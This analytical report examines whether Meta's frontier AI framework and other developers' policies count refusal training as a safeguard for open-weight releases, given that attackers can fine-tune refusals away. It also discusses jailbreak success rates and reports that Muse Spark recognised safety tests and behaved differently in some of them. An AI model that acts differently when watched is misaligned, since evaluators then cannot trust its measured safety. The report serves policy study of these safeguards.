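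Suppose Meta rates a model "high" for open release on this basis. Meta then has to judge the residual risk, and for an open release it assumes an attacker can continue the training. That attacker can remove the refusals and train the model for the harmful task, which is roughly what Meta's testers did to arrive at the rating. The second assessment should therefore show about the same capability as the first, and the model should stay at "high". Refusals would get almost no credit, although Meta could still offer the model through its own servers if the safeguards there were good enough.

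The wording does not strictly require this result. Meta promises to "consider" attackers who retrain the model but does not say what happens if they succeed. A reviewer could consider them, decide that few people would bother, and approve the release. In the cybersecurity section, Meta promises to check that a deployed model consistently refuses high-risk requests, but it gives no pass mark and does not say whether the check comes before or after retraining. It also promises to retest a highly capable model with the other safeguards available for the deployment, such as rate limits, identity controls and abuse monitoring, but these are not available for a downloaded model.

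Meta recognises that publishing a model's weights can change the risk. It commits to promptly updating a model's published risk report when a change in circumstances, such as a move from closed deployment to open release, materially alters the earlier assessment. Its choice of example may be a sign that Meta does not give refusals full credit in every setting, though the loss of filters and monitoring could also explain it.

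### The 80% and 40% criteria

In the section on chemical and biological weapons, Meta directly credits refusals as a risk mitigation. For each release decision, Meta assesses what level of refusals, in the model or the systems around it, may be enough to "meaningfully reduce risk" in each threat scenario. For a "high" model, Meta requires strong additional evidence that the mitigations can resist attacks. It also requires evidence that the model reliably refuses the requests in benchmark datasets, including under typical attacks.

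Meta illustrates the standard with BioTIER, a refusal test from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio that includes information that could support biological weapons development. The model must refuse or otherwise respond safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time under "all adversarial attacks within a typical adversarial attack portfolio". Meta may raise these requirements if the model's capabilities or deployment context increase the risk, but it does not specify by how much, or whether open weights are such a context.

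These requirements are lenient for a safeguard that determines which side of a risk threshold a model falls on. A model could barely pass while giving unsafe answers to one in five of the test's requests when asked plainly, and to three in five under attack. An attacker whose request is refused can also try again.

Meta's sentence about the 40% figure can be read in two ways. It may mean that the model must respond safely to at least 40% of requests under each attack taken separately. Someone who tries several attacks would then succeed much more often than the figure suggests. If four attacks each left 40% of requests safely answered, and their successes were independent, only 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%, of requests would withstand all four. Real attacks tend to succeed on the same easy requests, so the true figure would be higher, but it could still be far below 40%. Alternatively, the sentence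 may mean that 40% of requests must withstand every attack in the portfolio, which is a much stronger requirement.

### Does the attack portfolio include changes to the weights?

For an open release, the contents of the portfolio matter more than the percentages. Suppose a model rated "high" only for biological weapons responds safely to 95% of BioTIER requests when asked plainly, 60% under the most effective jailbreak, and 5% after an outsider has retrained it (these figures are invented). The model passes easily if the portfolio contains only prompts, but it fails if retraining counts as an attack. In that case, Meta's response to the "high" rating should prevent the release of the weights.

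There are decent arguments that the portfolio contains only prompts. The word "typical" suggests the common attacks that testers run on any model. Elsewhere in the framework, Meta's examples of mitigation tests include adversarial prompting, jailbreak attempts and red teaming (deliberate attempts by testers to make a system fail). Meta also wrote an explicit rule on fine-tuning for open weights into the cybersecurity section, and it could have put one beside the BioTIER criteria. And if retrained models refuse very little, a 40% requirement that covered retraining would effectively ban open release of nearly every "high" model, and one might expect Meta to state such a ban outright. On this reading, refusals get full credit because the criterion is how often the released model declines.

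The case for including retraining is stronger. Meta's passage on attackers who continue the training is specifically about testing whether mitigations work, and it names open-weight releases. It also comes in the general part of the section, before the separate rules for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological weapons, so it should govern both. The BioTIER figures are an example that covers external deployments of every kind, and a specific instruction about open weights should usually prevail over a general example when the two seem to conflict. Leaving retraining out would also be hard to defend on the merits, since only people with access to the weights or a fine-tuning service can carry out this attack.

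Still, Meta could comply with the letter of its framework on either reading. The two executives responsible for these decisions can approve a model, ask for more tests or require more mitigations, but the framework has no rule for a model that passes the prompt tests and fails after retraining. Meta could remove the ambiguity by stating whether the 40% must hold after an outsider has trained the model further. Until it does, the most useful safeguard is its promise to publish the scope of its mitigations, including a list of the attacks it used and why it chose them. If the list for an open release contains only prompts, readers will know that Meta didn't test whether the refusals survive retraining.

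### Room for partial credit

The framework also allows a reading between these two. Meta may consider what misuse would cost and whether attackers can overcome other barriers, including access to computing power. Retraining a large model takes computing power and some skill, and Meta's standard is that attacks should be realistic for the threat scenario. A reviewer could argue that retraining is realistic for a well-resourced group of experts but not for a small cell of beginners, and so count refusals as a partial safeguard against the beginners.

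This argument would help only some models. A model is "high" if it could substantially contribute to *any* threat scenario, so the mitigations must address every scenario the model affects. If a model would help both beginners and experts, stopping all of the beginners still leaves it at "high" because of the experts. The decision therefore depends on the lowest credit the mitigations earn in any scenario that put the model over the threshold.

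Partial credit could be decisive for a model that helps only beginners, for example by explaining material that experts already know. Even then, the reviewer would have to assume that beginners have no modified copy to download. Meta does not discuss such copies in its account of attackers. It does promise to prepare its test version with the tools of the "current ecosystem" in mind, which a cautious tester could take to include public tools for removing refusals.

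One rule in the framework covers modified models. If a change such as fine-tuning is not material, Meta presumes that the new version has the same risk level as the original and requires at least equivalent mitigations. This is sensible for versions Meta makes itself, but Meta cannot impose the rule on copies that other people modify, possibly to remove the mitigations.

### Meta's wider argument, and the framework it cited in October 2026

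Meta's case for wide access rests mostly on grounds other than refusals. In his essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues mainly about the balance of power. He thinks that restricting what individuals can do with AI leads towards centralisation, and that defenders will generally have more computing power than attackers and sometimes better models. He also argues that spreading cybersecurity capabilities helps protect the many systems that nobody would otherwise secure.

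He is more tentative about biological and chemical risk, calling for humility because there are few precedents. He notes that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely caused a significant problem, and suggests this may be because it pays less than cyberattacks.

If he is right, the pre-mitigation risk is lower than many people fear. Refusals would not necessarily remove a larger share of it, though, because a factor that lowers every group's expected harm by the same proportion cancels out of the formula for credit. The historical record is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from a period when such attacks required scarce expertise. In one of Meta's own threat scenarios, a model might supply that expertise to people who lack it.

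The essay's argument about benefits does not settle the matter either. Meta writes in the 2026 framework that it considers benefits as well as risks in its decisions, but its rule for a "high" model makes no exception for useful models.

Meta's newest framework, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, appears in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (15 October 2026). Meta evaluated Muse Spark Open in line with the framework and reported that the model met the thresholds required for release. Meta also wrote that it had given the model additional safety post-training because open weights "carry their own considerations".

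The announcement does not give the new thresholds or state whether Meta has kept the BioTIER figures and the passage on attackers who retrain a model. The extra safety training is compatible with any of the three positions on credit, since even a developer that gave refusals no credit might want them against casual misuse. Meeting the thresholds does not show that Meta credited refusals either, because the model may have been below "high" before any mitigation.

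## How Meta applied its rules to Muse Spark and Muse Spark Open

Muse Spark Open descends from Muse Spark, a closed model that Meta released in its Meta AI assistant in April 2026. Meta found that Muse Spark probably reached the "high" level for chemical and biological risk before safeguards, and published a long report on how it lowered that rating. Its announcement of Muse Spark Open is much shorter, so most of the evidence on how Meta may have treated refusals in the released weights comes from its reports on the closed models.

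### Why Muse Spark started at "high"

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, covers two kinds of chemical and biological test. Some measure scientific skills that have both legitimate and harmful uses, such as working out why a laboratory procedure failed. Others concern bottlenecks, the steps where a real attacker would otherwise probably get stuck.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, Muse Spark scored 49.7%, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (49.5%) and slightly above Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (46.9%). On the bottleneck tests it scored 66.7% for chemical threats, 50.0% for biological threats and 92.0% for carrying out an operation. An open-source model that Meta did not name scored 53.3%, 56.3% and 92.0%.

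Meta rated Muse Spark "high" because it was "unable to rule out" that a public deployment could materially contribute to one of its threat scenarios. These results did not prove that the model would help anyone build a weapon, so this is a cautious way to apply the threshold. It also means that better evidence could lower the rating of a similar model that was no less capable.

Meta left Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.6 out of this comparison because it refused so many of the questions.

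In cybersecurity, Meta rated Muse Spark "moderate or lower", mainly because the model was not very good at hacking. It solved 65.4% of Cybench challenges in a single attempt, compared with 93.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Muse Spark solved none of the ten scenarios in CyScenarioBench. Meta also cited the model's refusals and the company's monitoring for misuse as support. It is unclear whether either affected the rating, since the model's limited skill was already a sufficient reason for it.

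### The refusal results

Muse Spark scored best of the four models on both the chemical and biological refusal tests, but its results under attack were more mixed.

| Test | Measure | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioTIER | Refusals (higher is safer) | 98.0% | 75.4% | 95.4% | 59.2% |
| Chemical agents | Refusals (higher is safer) | 99.4% | 88.4% | 97.6% | 96.6% |
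| StrongREJECT v2 | Successful attacks (lower is safer) | 44.6% | 37.6% | 31.7% | 81.7% |
| Cyber misuse | Successful attacks (lower is safer) | 9.0% | 59.0% | 31.7% | 32.8% |

The BioTIER result is well above the 80% that Meta gives as an example criterion in its framework. Neither GPT-5.4 nor Gemini 3.1 Pro would have met that criterion.

Persistent attackers had more success. In the StrongREJECT test, an attacking language model adapted its approach over several turns and got Muse Spark to break Meta's content policies 44.6% of the time. The test covers disallowed requests in general, so the result provides little evidence about weapons in particular and isn't comparable to Meta's 40% criterion for BioTIER under attack. An outside team of human testers also found a few working jailbreaks, most of which Meta patched in Meta AI before launch.

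All of these attacks relied on prompts, which makes sense for a closed model but leaves open how well the refusals would survive retraining.

Muse Spark may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that it recognised tests more often than any model Apollo had previously observed. Meta's follow-up found an effect on behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or launch decisions. This probably matters little for the risk rating, but it is another reason not to assume that a refusal score will hold in everyday use.

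### The layers that a download keeps

Meta used several mitigations to bring the chemical and biological rating down to "moderate or lower". The model refuses requests on dangerous topics, including some with legitimate uses. Other systems detect and deter people who persist in malicious use, and Meta monitors behaviour over longer periods for signs of a potential attacker. Meta's April announcement also listed training data filtering as a protection.

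If Meta had published Muse Spark's weights, the only safeguards to go with them would have been its refusals and the effects of the filtering. Meta ran the BioTIER and chemical tests on the deployed system, so the 98.0% refusal score may partly reflect safeguards outside the model.

In the cyber misuse test, attackers succeeded 9.0% of the time against the model alone and 8.2% of the time against the full Meta AI system, so most of the protection came from the model rather than the surrounding system. The same may be true for chemical and biological requests, although Meta had more reason to add filters there because it had found "high" risk in that area.

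The "moderate or lower" rating applies to all the safeguards together, so it does not automatically carry over to a release that includes only some of them. Refusals might have been enough on their own, or they might have been enough only because monitoring would catch people who kept trying.

### Two more closed versions

Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (3 June 2026) covers the next version of the model. Meta again could not rule out "high" chemical and biological risk without safeguards, and it judged the mitigations it had built for Muse Spark adequate for this version too.

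In July, Meta began offering Muse Spark 1.1 to outside developers, who could connect it to their own tools. According to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, the company could no longer rule out "high" risk in cybersecurity before mitigations either. Safeguards for a more capable successor would therefore probably have to cover two areas of risk. Meta still hosted version 1.1 itself, so it could use account controls and monitoring, which it would lose if it released version 1.2 with open weights.

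### The August announcement and Zuckerberg's reasons

On 10 August 2026, Meta released the weights of a small model, Muse Glimmer, and said it would open a version of Muse Spark 1.2 in the coming weeks, as Axios reported in *Zuckerberg* (2026). Zuckerberg published his essay on the balance of power the same day. Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands* quotes his promise to "resume releasing some open source models soon" now that the company's new AI division was up and running.

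In the essay that Meta published, he gives several reasons for openness, none of which depends on the models still refusing harmful requests after release. He expects open models to account for a large share of AI use worldwide and wants American ones to lead. He also argues that the most dangerous course for human control over AI would be for leading companies to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. As an example of the security benefits, he mentions that Hugging Face, the model-hosting company, had recently used open models to patch vulnerabilities while handling a security incident.

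Zuckerberg wants developers to keep reducing the biological and chemical risks of their models, but he puts more weight on controlling the physical production of harmful materials, which he expects to be easier than controlling knowledge. He writes that if harmful examples begin to emerge, "we should adjust our strategy", though for an open release that adjustment could only apply to the next model.

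The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that critics thought Zuckerberg was not fully reckoning with the risks of rapid AI development. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, cited at least three recent cases in which AI models, including Meta's, had hacked other companies. His objection carries some weight because Meta had been unable to rule out "high" cybersecurity risk for Muse Spark 1.1 a month earlier.

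According to Axios, Zuckerberg also promised that Meta's independent board would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether releases met them.

### Muse Glimmer did not need credit for refusals

Muse Glimmer is a model with about 30 billion parameters that Meta derived from Muse Spark to run on personal computers. The model card, which appears in Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, says that Glimmer falls outside the framework's definition of frontier AI because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta still assessed it as a precaution and rated it "moderate or lower" in all three risk areas.

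Meta based Glimmer's rating for chemical and biological risk on the model's capability. It compared Glimmer with models of similar size and with Kimi K3, a larger open-weight model from China, and found that Glimmer was unlikely to enable new threats. The bottleneck tests supported the same conclusion. Meta also trained Glimmer to refuse harmful requests, but the comparison with other models would have supported the release without any credit for refusals.

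The cybersecurity rating is less well supported. In its card for Glimmer, Meta infers the rating from Glimmer being broadly weaker than the first Muse Spark, which had the same rating. But Meta had rated Muse Spark as a hosted product, and its framework calls for testing hacking skills after fine-tuning if the company plans an open release. A rating for a hosted model is not good evidence of what someone could train a downloaded one to do, though Glimmer may be weak enough that this makes no difference.

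The card also gives Kimi K3's scores on six tests of scientific knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting that Meta had used for Muse Spark.

| Test | Muse Spark (closed) | Kimi K3 (open) | Muse Glimmer (open) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBCT | 54.4% | 58.9% | 41.5% |
| HPCT | 55.7% | 59.6% | 52.3% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 49.7% | 48.0% | 37.0% |
| WMDP, biology | 88.4% | 89.1% | 86.5% |
| WMDP, chemistry | 85.6% | 84.2% | 75.2% |
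| ProtocolQA | 87.3% | 81.9% | 80.2% |

Kimi K3 did better than Muse Spark on three tests and worse on the other three. So by August, people could apparently download a model with about as much relevant knowledge as one Meta had rated "high" before safeguards. These tests alone do not determine a risk rating, and Meta's bottleneck tests may better measure what an attacker needs. Still, Meta could have argued that opening Muse Spark 1.2 would add little marginal risk, much as it had for Glimmer.

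### What Meta disclosed about Muse Spark Open

Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026. The model has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion at a time. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as the promised version of Muse Spark 1.2.

Meta already had stronger models when it released Muse Spark Open. It had released Muse Spark 1.3 at the start of September, and Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that Meta would not say whether it would open the weights. Three days before Muse Spark Open, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced the company's most capable models, which Meta offered only through its own services. Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, cited security and performance as the reasons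 Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology.

Wang's comment suggests that Meta does not think refusals make a downloaded model as safe as a hosted one. If Meta thought they did, it would have less reason to withhold its strongest model on security grounds. But "security" is a broad word, and Meta's inability to filter or monitor downloaded copies could explain the policy even if Meta gives refusal training full credit as a mitigation. Meta also has a commercial interest in keeping its best model to itself.

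Besides the additional safety training and the thresholds that the model met, Meta reported in the release announcement only that the results "demonstrate strong safeguards across risk categories measured". The announcement does not give the model's rating before mitigation or mention a test after adversarial fine-tuning, an outside safety test, or a review by the independent board. Meta referred readers to a model card on Hugging Face for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report "soon".

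Outside testing of the original Muse Spark is only a partial substitute. It includes Apollo's work, the human testers' jailbreaks, and a benchmark described in the University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model*. The benchmark's 5,874 scenarios put a model under pressure, for example by limiting its resources, and record whether it chooses dangerous tools. Muse Spark was less likely to choose them than other leading models. This is reassuring about the model as Meta trained it, but further training can change this behavior as well as the refusals.

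### How realistic is retraining for this model?

An 816-billion-parameter model is hard for most people to retrain. Since Meta's framework lets a reviewer consider attackers' computing power, the refusals in Muse Spark Open might get more credit than those in a small model like Glimmer.

Meta promotes Muse Spark Open as easy to run and customise. Two Mac Studio desktop computers with Apple's M5 Ultra chip can run it, and Meta encourages developers to tune it with TorchTitan, a PyTorch tool. PyTorch supported both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for the model on the day of its release. These tools have many legitimate uses. Training a model this large takes far more hardware than running it, but a well-equipped team could do it, and anyone able to run the original could then run the team's modified copy.

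Meta released the weights under its own licence, and Mixpeek, a software vendor, describes the Hugging Face download as gated. Gating can deter some people and record who requested access, but it does not control what happens to the file afterwards. Some developers will instead use the model through hosting companies, which can add filters and close accounts, but these measures only affect people who choose a host that applies them.

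### Did Meta credit the refusals?

According to the earlier reports, Meta could not rule out a "high" rating before mitigation for the first Muse Spark, Muse Spark Contemplating or version 1.1, so it is fairly likely that Muse Spark 1.2 would also have been "high" before mitigation under the April framework. If it was, and the newer framework kept the same rules, Meta needed a mitigation to bring the open model's rating down to "moderate or lower". The extra safety training is the only new mitigation Meta names, which would suggest that Meta credited refusal training with reducing the risk.

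But Meta may also have judged the model below "high" without them. All three earlier ratings rested on doubt, which further testing could have reduced. Meta might also have compared the model with Kimi K3 and found little marginal risk. Or the thresholds might be different in the new framework.

It is also possible that the "additional safety post-training" did more than strengthen refusals. Meta could have tried to remove dangerous knowledge, or tested whether the new safeguards survive retraining and found that they do. Credit would then be based on measured durability, which is much better evidence than a refusal score from an unmodified model. Such a result would be impressive, and one might expect Meta to have mentioned it in the announcement.

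The announcement and the earlier reports therefore do not show whether Meta credited refusals, and they are consistent with either reading of the framework's rules. Even if Meta did, that would not establish a general policy, because people could already download a model with comparable scientific knowledge when Muse Spark Open was released, and Meta might be stricter with a model well ahead of other open ones. A year without a catastrophic attack after the release would not show that the refusals had worked, since such attacks are rare anyway.

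Two results would settle most of the question, and Meta would most naturally report them in the model card and the full report. The first is the model's risk rating after testers have removed its refusals and trained it for the harmful task. If that rating is "moderate or lower", the release did not depend on refusals. If it is "high", the second result needed is how often the model still refuses BioTIER requests after the same kind of retraining. A low refusal rate would mean that Meta either credited refusals that an attacker can remove or relied on a mitigation that its announcement does not name.

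## How other developers, public codes and laws count refusals

A risk rating for Muse Spark Open without its refusals would show whether Meta's release depended on them. OpenAI and Thinking Machines have reported such tests on their own open-weight models, and both based their release decisions on what the model could do without refusals. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and the developer Z.AI have turned the same idea into a general framework. Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 is harder to classify. Public rules in Europe and the United States leave much of the judgement to developers.

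### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss without refusals

Developers of earlier open-weight models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, estimated possible harms by reporting how often the model refused unsafe prompts. Wallace and colleagues criticized this practice because it tests only the version the developer releases. To find out what a determined attacker could make of gpt-oss-120b, they assumed one with expertise in machine learning, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch but could train an existing one much further.

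OpenAI made two kinds of modified model for the study and kept both private. For the first, it only trained away the refusals, and the model then refused almost no unsafe prompts and kept its score on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions. For the second, OpenAI also trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity.

Scores on Gryphon Free Response, a biology test that requires long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, depend heavily on which version of the model is tested. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the version trained for biology scored higher than human experts, who score about 20%.

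The biology version did less well on practical laboratory problems. OpenAI compared it with a version of o3 that also did not refuse.

| Test | What it covers | Expert baseline | Biology version of gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Written answers on creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts, below o3 |
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find in publications | 80% | One point above o3 |
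| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 54% | Below the experts and o3 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Diagnosing failures in unpublished laboratory procedures | 80th percentile of 12 experts with PhDs | Below the experts and o3 |

OpenAI and SecureBio also ran four outside tests, on which the biology version did about as well as o3 on average. Although o3 was below the "High" threshold in biology, it may not have been far below, because OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent as "High". The biology version's margin of safety is therefore uncertain.

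The cybersecurity results provide little evidence about refusals, because the released model never refused the test tasks. OpenAI trained the model on 264 hacking challenges and tested it on a separate professional-level set. Its score rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. In five simulated networks, none of the models completed an attack without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach a 75% success rate on the professional set. That many attempts might be practical for a well-resourced attacker searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter someone who had to stay hidden on a live system.

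Most of the failures came from weaknesses in general skills, such as giving up too early or misjudging time limits. A later model with better general skills could therefore be much better at hacking, even if nobody trained it specifically to hack.

### Why OpenAI released the model, and how far the study supports the decision

OpenAI released gpt-oss both because the modified models stayed below "High" and because other open-weight models already came close to them on most of the biology tests. It compared them with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, all from Chinese developers. OpenAI did not give these three the same extra training, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could get from them and overestimated how much gpt-oss would add.

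The comparison with the "High" threshold is less cautious. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small, with no examples of real-world attacks on previously unknown software flaws, and that they used simple tools. They also did not add back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. An attacker who did better on any of these points might produce a more capable model, so the study's "worst case" is better understood as a strong attempt than as an upper limit.

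METR (2025) reviewed the method before the release under a nondisclosure agreement. It made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it had adopted nine. One of the most urgent was to report refusal rates before and after the adversarial training, and to separate questions the model failed because it refused from those it failed because it lacked the ability. OpenAI responded by publishing results for the model with only its refusals removed. The distinction between refusal and inability is the right one for deciding whether to credit refusal training, since failures caused by refusal may disappear after someone retrains the model.

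METR was less satisfied with OpenAI's account of the threshold. It considered ProtocolQA especially important because o3 had beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology evaluations OpenAI used at the time. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical capability, but did not share them or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders can therefore see that the modified model scored below experts on some tests, but can't check how close it came to "High".

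The review also did not cover an attacker with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that substantially retrains the model for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights. The company might intend no harm, but less capable people could build on its work.

OpenAI's test gave refusals no credit, but its written rules are less clear. OpenAI considers evaluation results, threat models, "available safeguards, and more" when making decisions about "High" capability. A future reviewer could count refusals as a safeguard for a model that scored above the threshold when tested without refusals.

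### Will OpenAI use the same test again?

In the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI says it has long held that tests of open weights would ideally "reflect the range of ways that downstream actors can modify the model". This suggests that it would test later open models in the same way, though "ideally" is not a firm commitment.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, which classify content according to a written policy, are a weak test of that view. Thinking Machines notes that OpenAI fine-tuned them from the gpt-oss weights, so the original study probably covers most of what an attacker could do with them. An open model built from a new and more capable base would be a better test, particularly if it scored above "High" without its refusals. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach that level if progress continued. They thought safe releases would then require new approaches,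 such as ways to stop users from tuning a model for certain tasks.

### Thinking Machines' two questions

When Thinking Machines considers opening a model's weights, it asks whether the model is safe and whether the ecosystem is ready. To assess safety, it looks at which harmful tasks the model can complete, how accessible the model is, and what happens if someone removes the guardrails. Ecosystem readiness concerns defences outside the model, such as whether organisations can patch their systems early and catch attacks in progress.

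Under the ecosystem question, a developer can release a more dangerous model without giving refusals any credit. If software companies fix the flaws that a model could exploit, the model becomes less dangerous, even if someone retrains it. The company accepts that, for this reason, a model it holds back today may be safe enough to open later. This seems a sounder basis for release than refusals, but improvements like these are hard to measure, and progress in one field may not help in another, as faster patching does nothing about biological weapons.

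The company assessed Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model it released in July 2026, in three ways. Its internal tests covered weapons and hacking, broader misuse, and harmful prompts in 17 languages that combined text, images and audio. Four outside organisations also tested the model before release, including FAR.AI, which covered weapons and cybersecurity. The third part was the company's worst-case testing. The company also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle several media, or the ease of customising it, might make existing dangers easier to exploit, which a comparison of test scores could miss.

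Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports refusal scores for the released model. On the adversarial part of FORTRESS, a safety benchmark, Inkling scored 78.0%, compared with 77.6% for Nvidia's open Nemotron 3 Ultra, 36.0% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 96.0% for Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5. All nine models compared on another test, StrongREJECT, scored between 98.0% and 99.8%. Muse Spark did far worse on Meta's harder version of StrongREJECT, so a refusal score can depend heavily on how hard the testers try to get harmful answers.

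If refusals received full credit, Inkling would get a much larger reduction in estimated risk than DeepSeek's model because of its FORTRESS score, even though a capable attacker could remove the refusals from either. Inkling's developer did not use the scores this way. It based its conclusion about weapons and hacking partly on variants with suppressed refusals. The card does not give those variants' scores, so the conclusion is harder to check than OpenAI's.

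The card also advises businesses that use Inkling to add their own filters "rather than relying on the model's refusals alone". This is good advice for a company running a chatbot, whose users cannot alter the weights.

Thinking Machines has not had to apply the approach to the hardest case, because Inkling was less capable than the best models available. The company says it has not yet settled what evidence should justify each wider stage of access or what should make it stop, and it plans to publish a more detailed framework. Until then, its policy gives refusals no credit when assessing a model but has no stated limit on how dangerous an openly released model may be.

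### Concordia AI and Z.AI's three zones

Tse and colleagues' November 2026 framework for Concordia AI and Z.AI comes closest to a general rule against crediting refusal training in open-weight models. They rate an open model by its worst case and a closed model as its provider runs it, so they want an open model to count as crossing a risk threshold at a lower level of capability, as measured in the released version.

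They set thresholds by weighing the model's capabilities, the people who might misuse it and the settings in which it may run against society's ability to withstand the harm. The result puts the model into one of three zones:

- **Green:** the developer can publish the weights in full. The remaining risk must be broadly acceptable for the original model and for potential modified versions, including uncensored and maliciously fine-tuned ones.
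- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only with mitigations by the developer and by the platforms that host the model. The developer uses a restricted or staged release, for example by giving access only to vetted researchers or by hosting the model while it evaluates whether to publish the weights.
- **Red:** the developer suspends or postpones the release. If a model enters this zone after its weights are public, other organisations have to limit the damage, because the developer can't withdraw it.

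Refusal training earns no credit toward the green zone. A model that would be acceptable only because it refuses dangerous requests cannot be green, since an uncensored version would fail the test.

The rule for judging what risk remains is more flexible. Tse and colleagues write that "Residual risk assessment depends on safeguard durability", so refusals could earn credit if they survived further training. This is better than never giving credit, because it rewards developers for making durable safeguards. For now the result should be nearly the same, because Tse and colleagues also warn that a few steps of fine-tuning can often remove current safeguards. They add that evaluations can make safeguards look more durable than they are, and ask developers to report wider uncertainty for open models than for hosted ones.

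The framework also recommends estimating the "safety gap" before training begins. This is the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. Research it cites found that the gap grows with model size. If that pattern holds, fully crediting refusals would cause larger errors for more powerful models, whose release decisions matter most.

In the yellow zone, the framework permits staged release, among other options. The last stage may be publishing the weights, but the framework does not state exactly what must be true before then. A strict reviewer would require the model to reach the green zone first, which is probably the intended meaning, since the framework recommends reducing risk repeatedly until it is acceptable. A lenient reviewer might only require that the earlier stages pass without an incident. Refusals could then earn credit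 indirectly, because a trial on the developer's own servers would show how the model behaves with its safeguards in place.

There are no numerical cut-offs between the zones either. Tse and colleagues call for a "holistic judgment", so two reviewers could agree on every test result and still put a model in different zones.

### How Z.AI released GLM-5.3

Z.AI faced this kind of decision in August 2026, three months before the framework appeared. It announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but delayed releasing the weights because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.AI published the weights on 28 August.

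The concern had a clear basis in Z.AI's published scores, which Cornelißen (2026) lists in *GLM-5.3*. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find vulnerabilities, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5, up from 77.2 for the previous version and slightly above Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit flaws, its score rose from 24.4 to 54.4, though it still trailed both closed models at exploitation. Z.AI wrote that these abilities had developed faster than it expected.

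Z.AI tested and strengthened its safety controls during the delay. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that the company added safeguards so that the model would reject malicious requests but still help with legitimate defensive testing. It also limited sensitive exploit features to vetted partners. Neither measure restricts someone who has the weights. If Z.AI considered the model too dangerous to open on 14 August but safe enough two weeks later because it refused more requests, it credited refusals as a mitigation.

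The delay may also have helped in a way that does not depend on refusals. Z.AI published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities it had found in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel. Once a project's maintainers fix a flaw, attackers cannot use it against updated systems, whatever model they have. But two weeks is a short time to fix so many flaws, and many organisations are slow to install updates.

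The GLM-5.3 licence does little to prevent modification. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release, says that the licence permits fine-tuning and commercial use. Only organisations that have annual revenue above $10 billion and want to offer the model to others as a service must undergo a security review. This exempts the small groups most likely to produce an uncensored version.

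Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release but do not assign it to a zone or report how capable it was after adversarial fine-tuning. The case therefore shows that a developer was willing to delay releasing its weights for safety reasons, but not that the model met the green zone's standard. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. His organisation later wrote the framework with Z.AI, so he is not fully independent, but the delay is still a meaningful precedent.

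### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act exempts open-source general-purpose models from some of its requirements, but Constantin notes that this exemption does not apply to models the law classifies as carrying systemic risk. The developer of such a model must therefore assess and reduce that risk even if it publishes the weights.

Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. In its safety and security chapter, signatories commit to mitigations that are robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning and jailbreaks, and to taking into account how they release the model. Refusals in downloadable weights are unlikely to meet this standard easily, because anyone with the weights can try to remove them by fine-tuning.

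The Code lists training a model to refuse as an example of a possible mitigation and leaves room for judgement about how much robustness is enough, so it does not rule out credit for refusals. A developer could argue that refusals are sufficient against beginners, as a reviewer could under Meta's framework. But a developer would find it hard to argue that testing only with prompts is adequate for an open release, since the Code explicitly mentions fine-tuning attacks.

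OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and IBM, which have all published open-weight models, signed the Code in 2025. Meta declined to sign, so it still has to comply with the Act but has not made the Code's more specific commitment on fine-tuning attacks.

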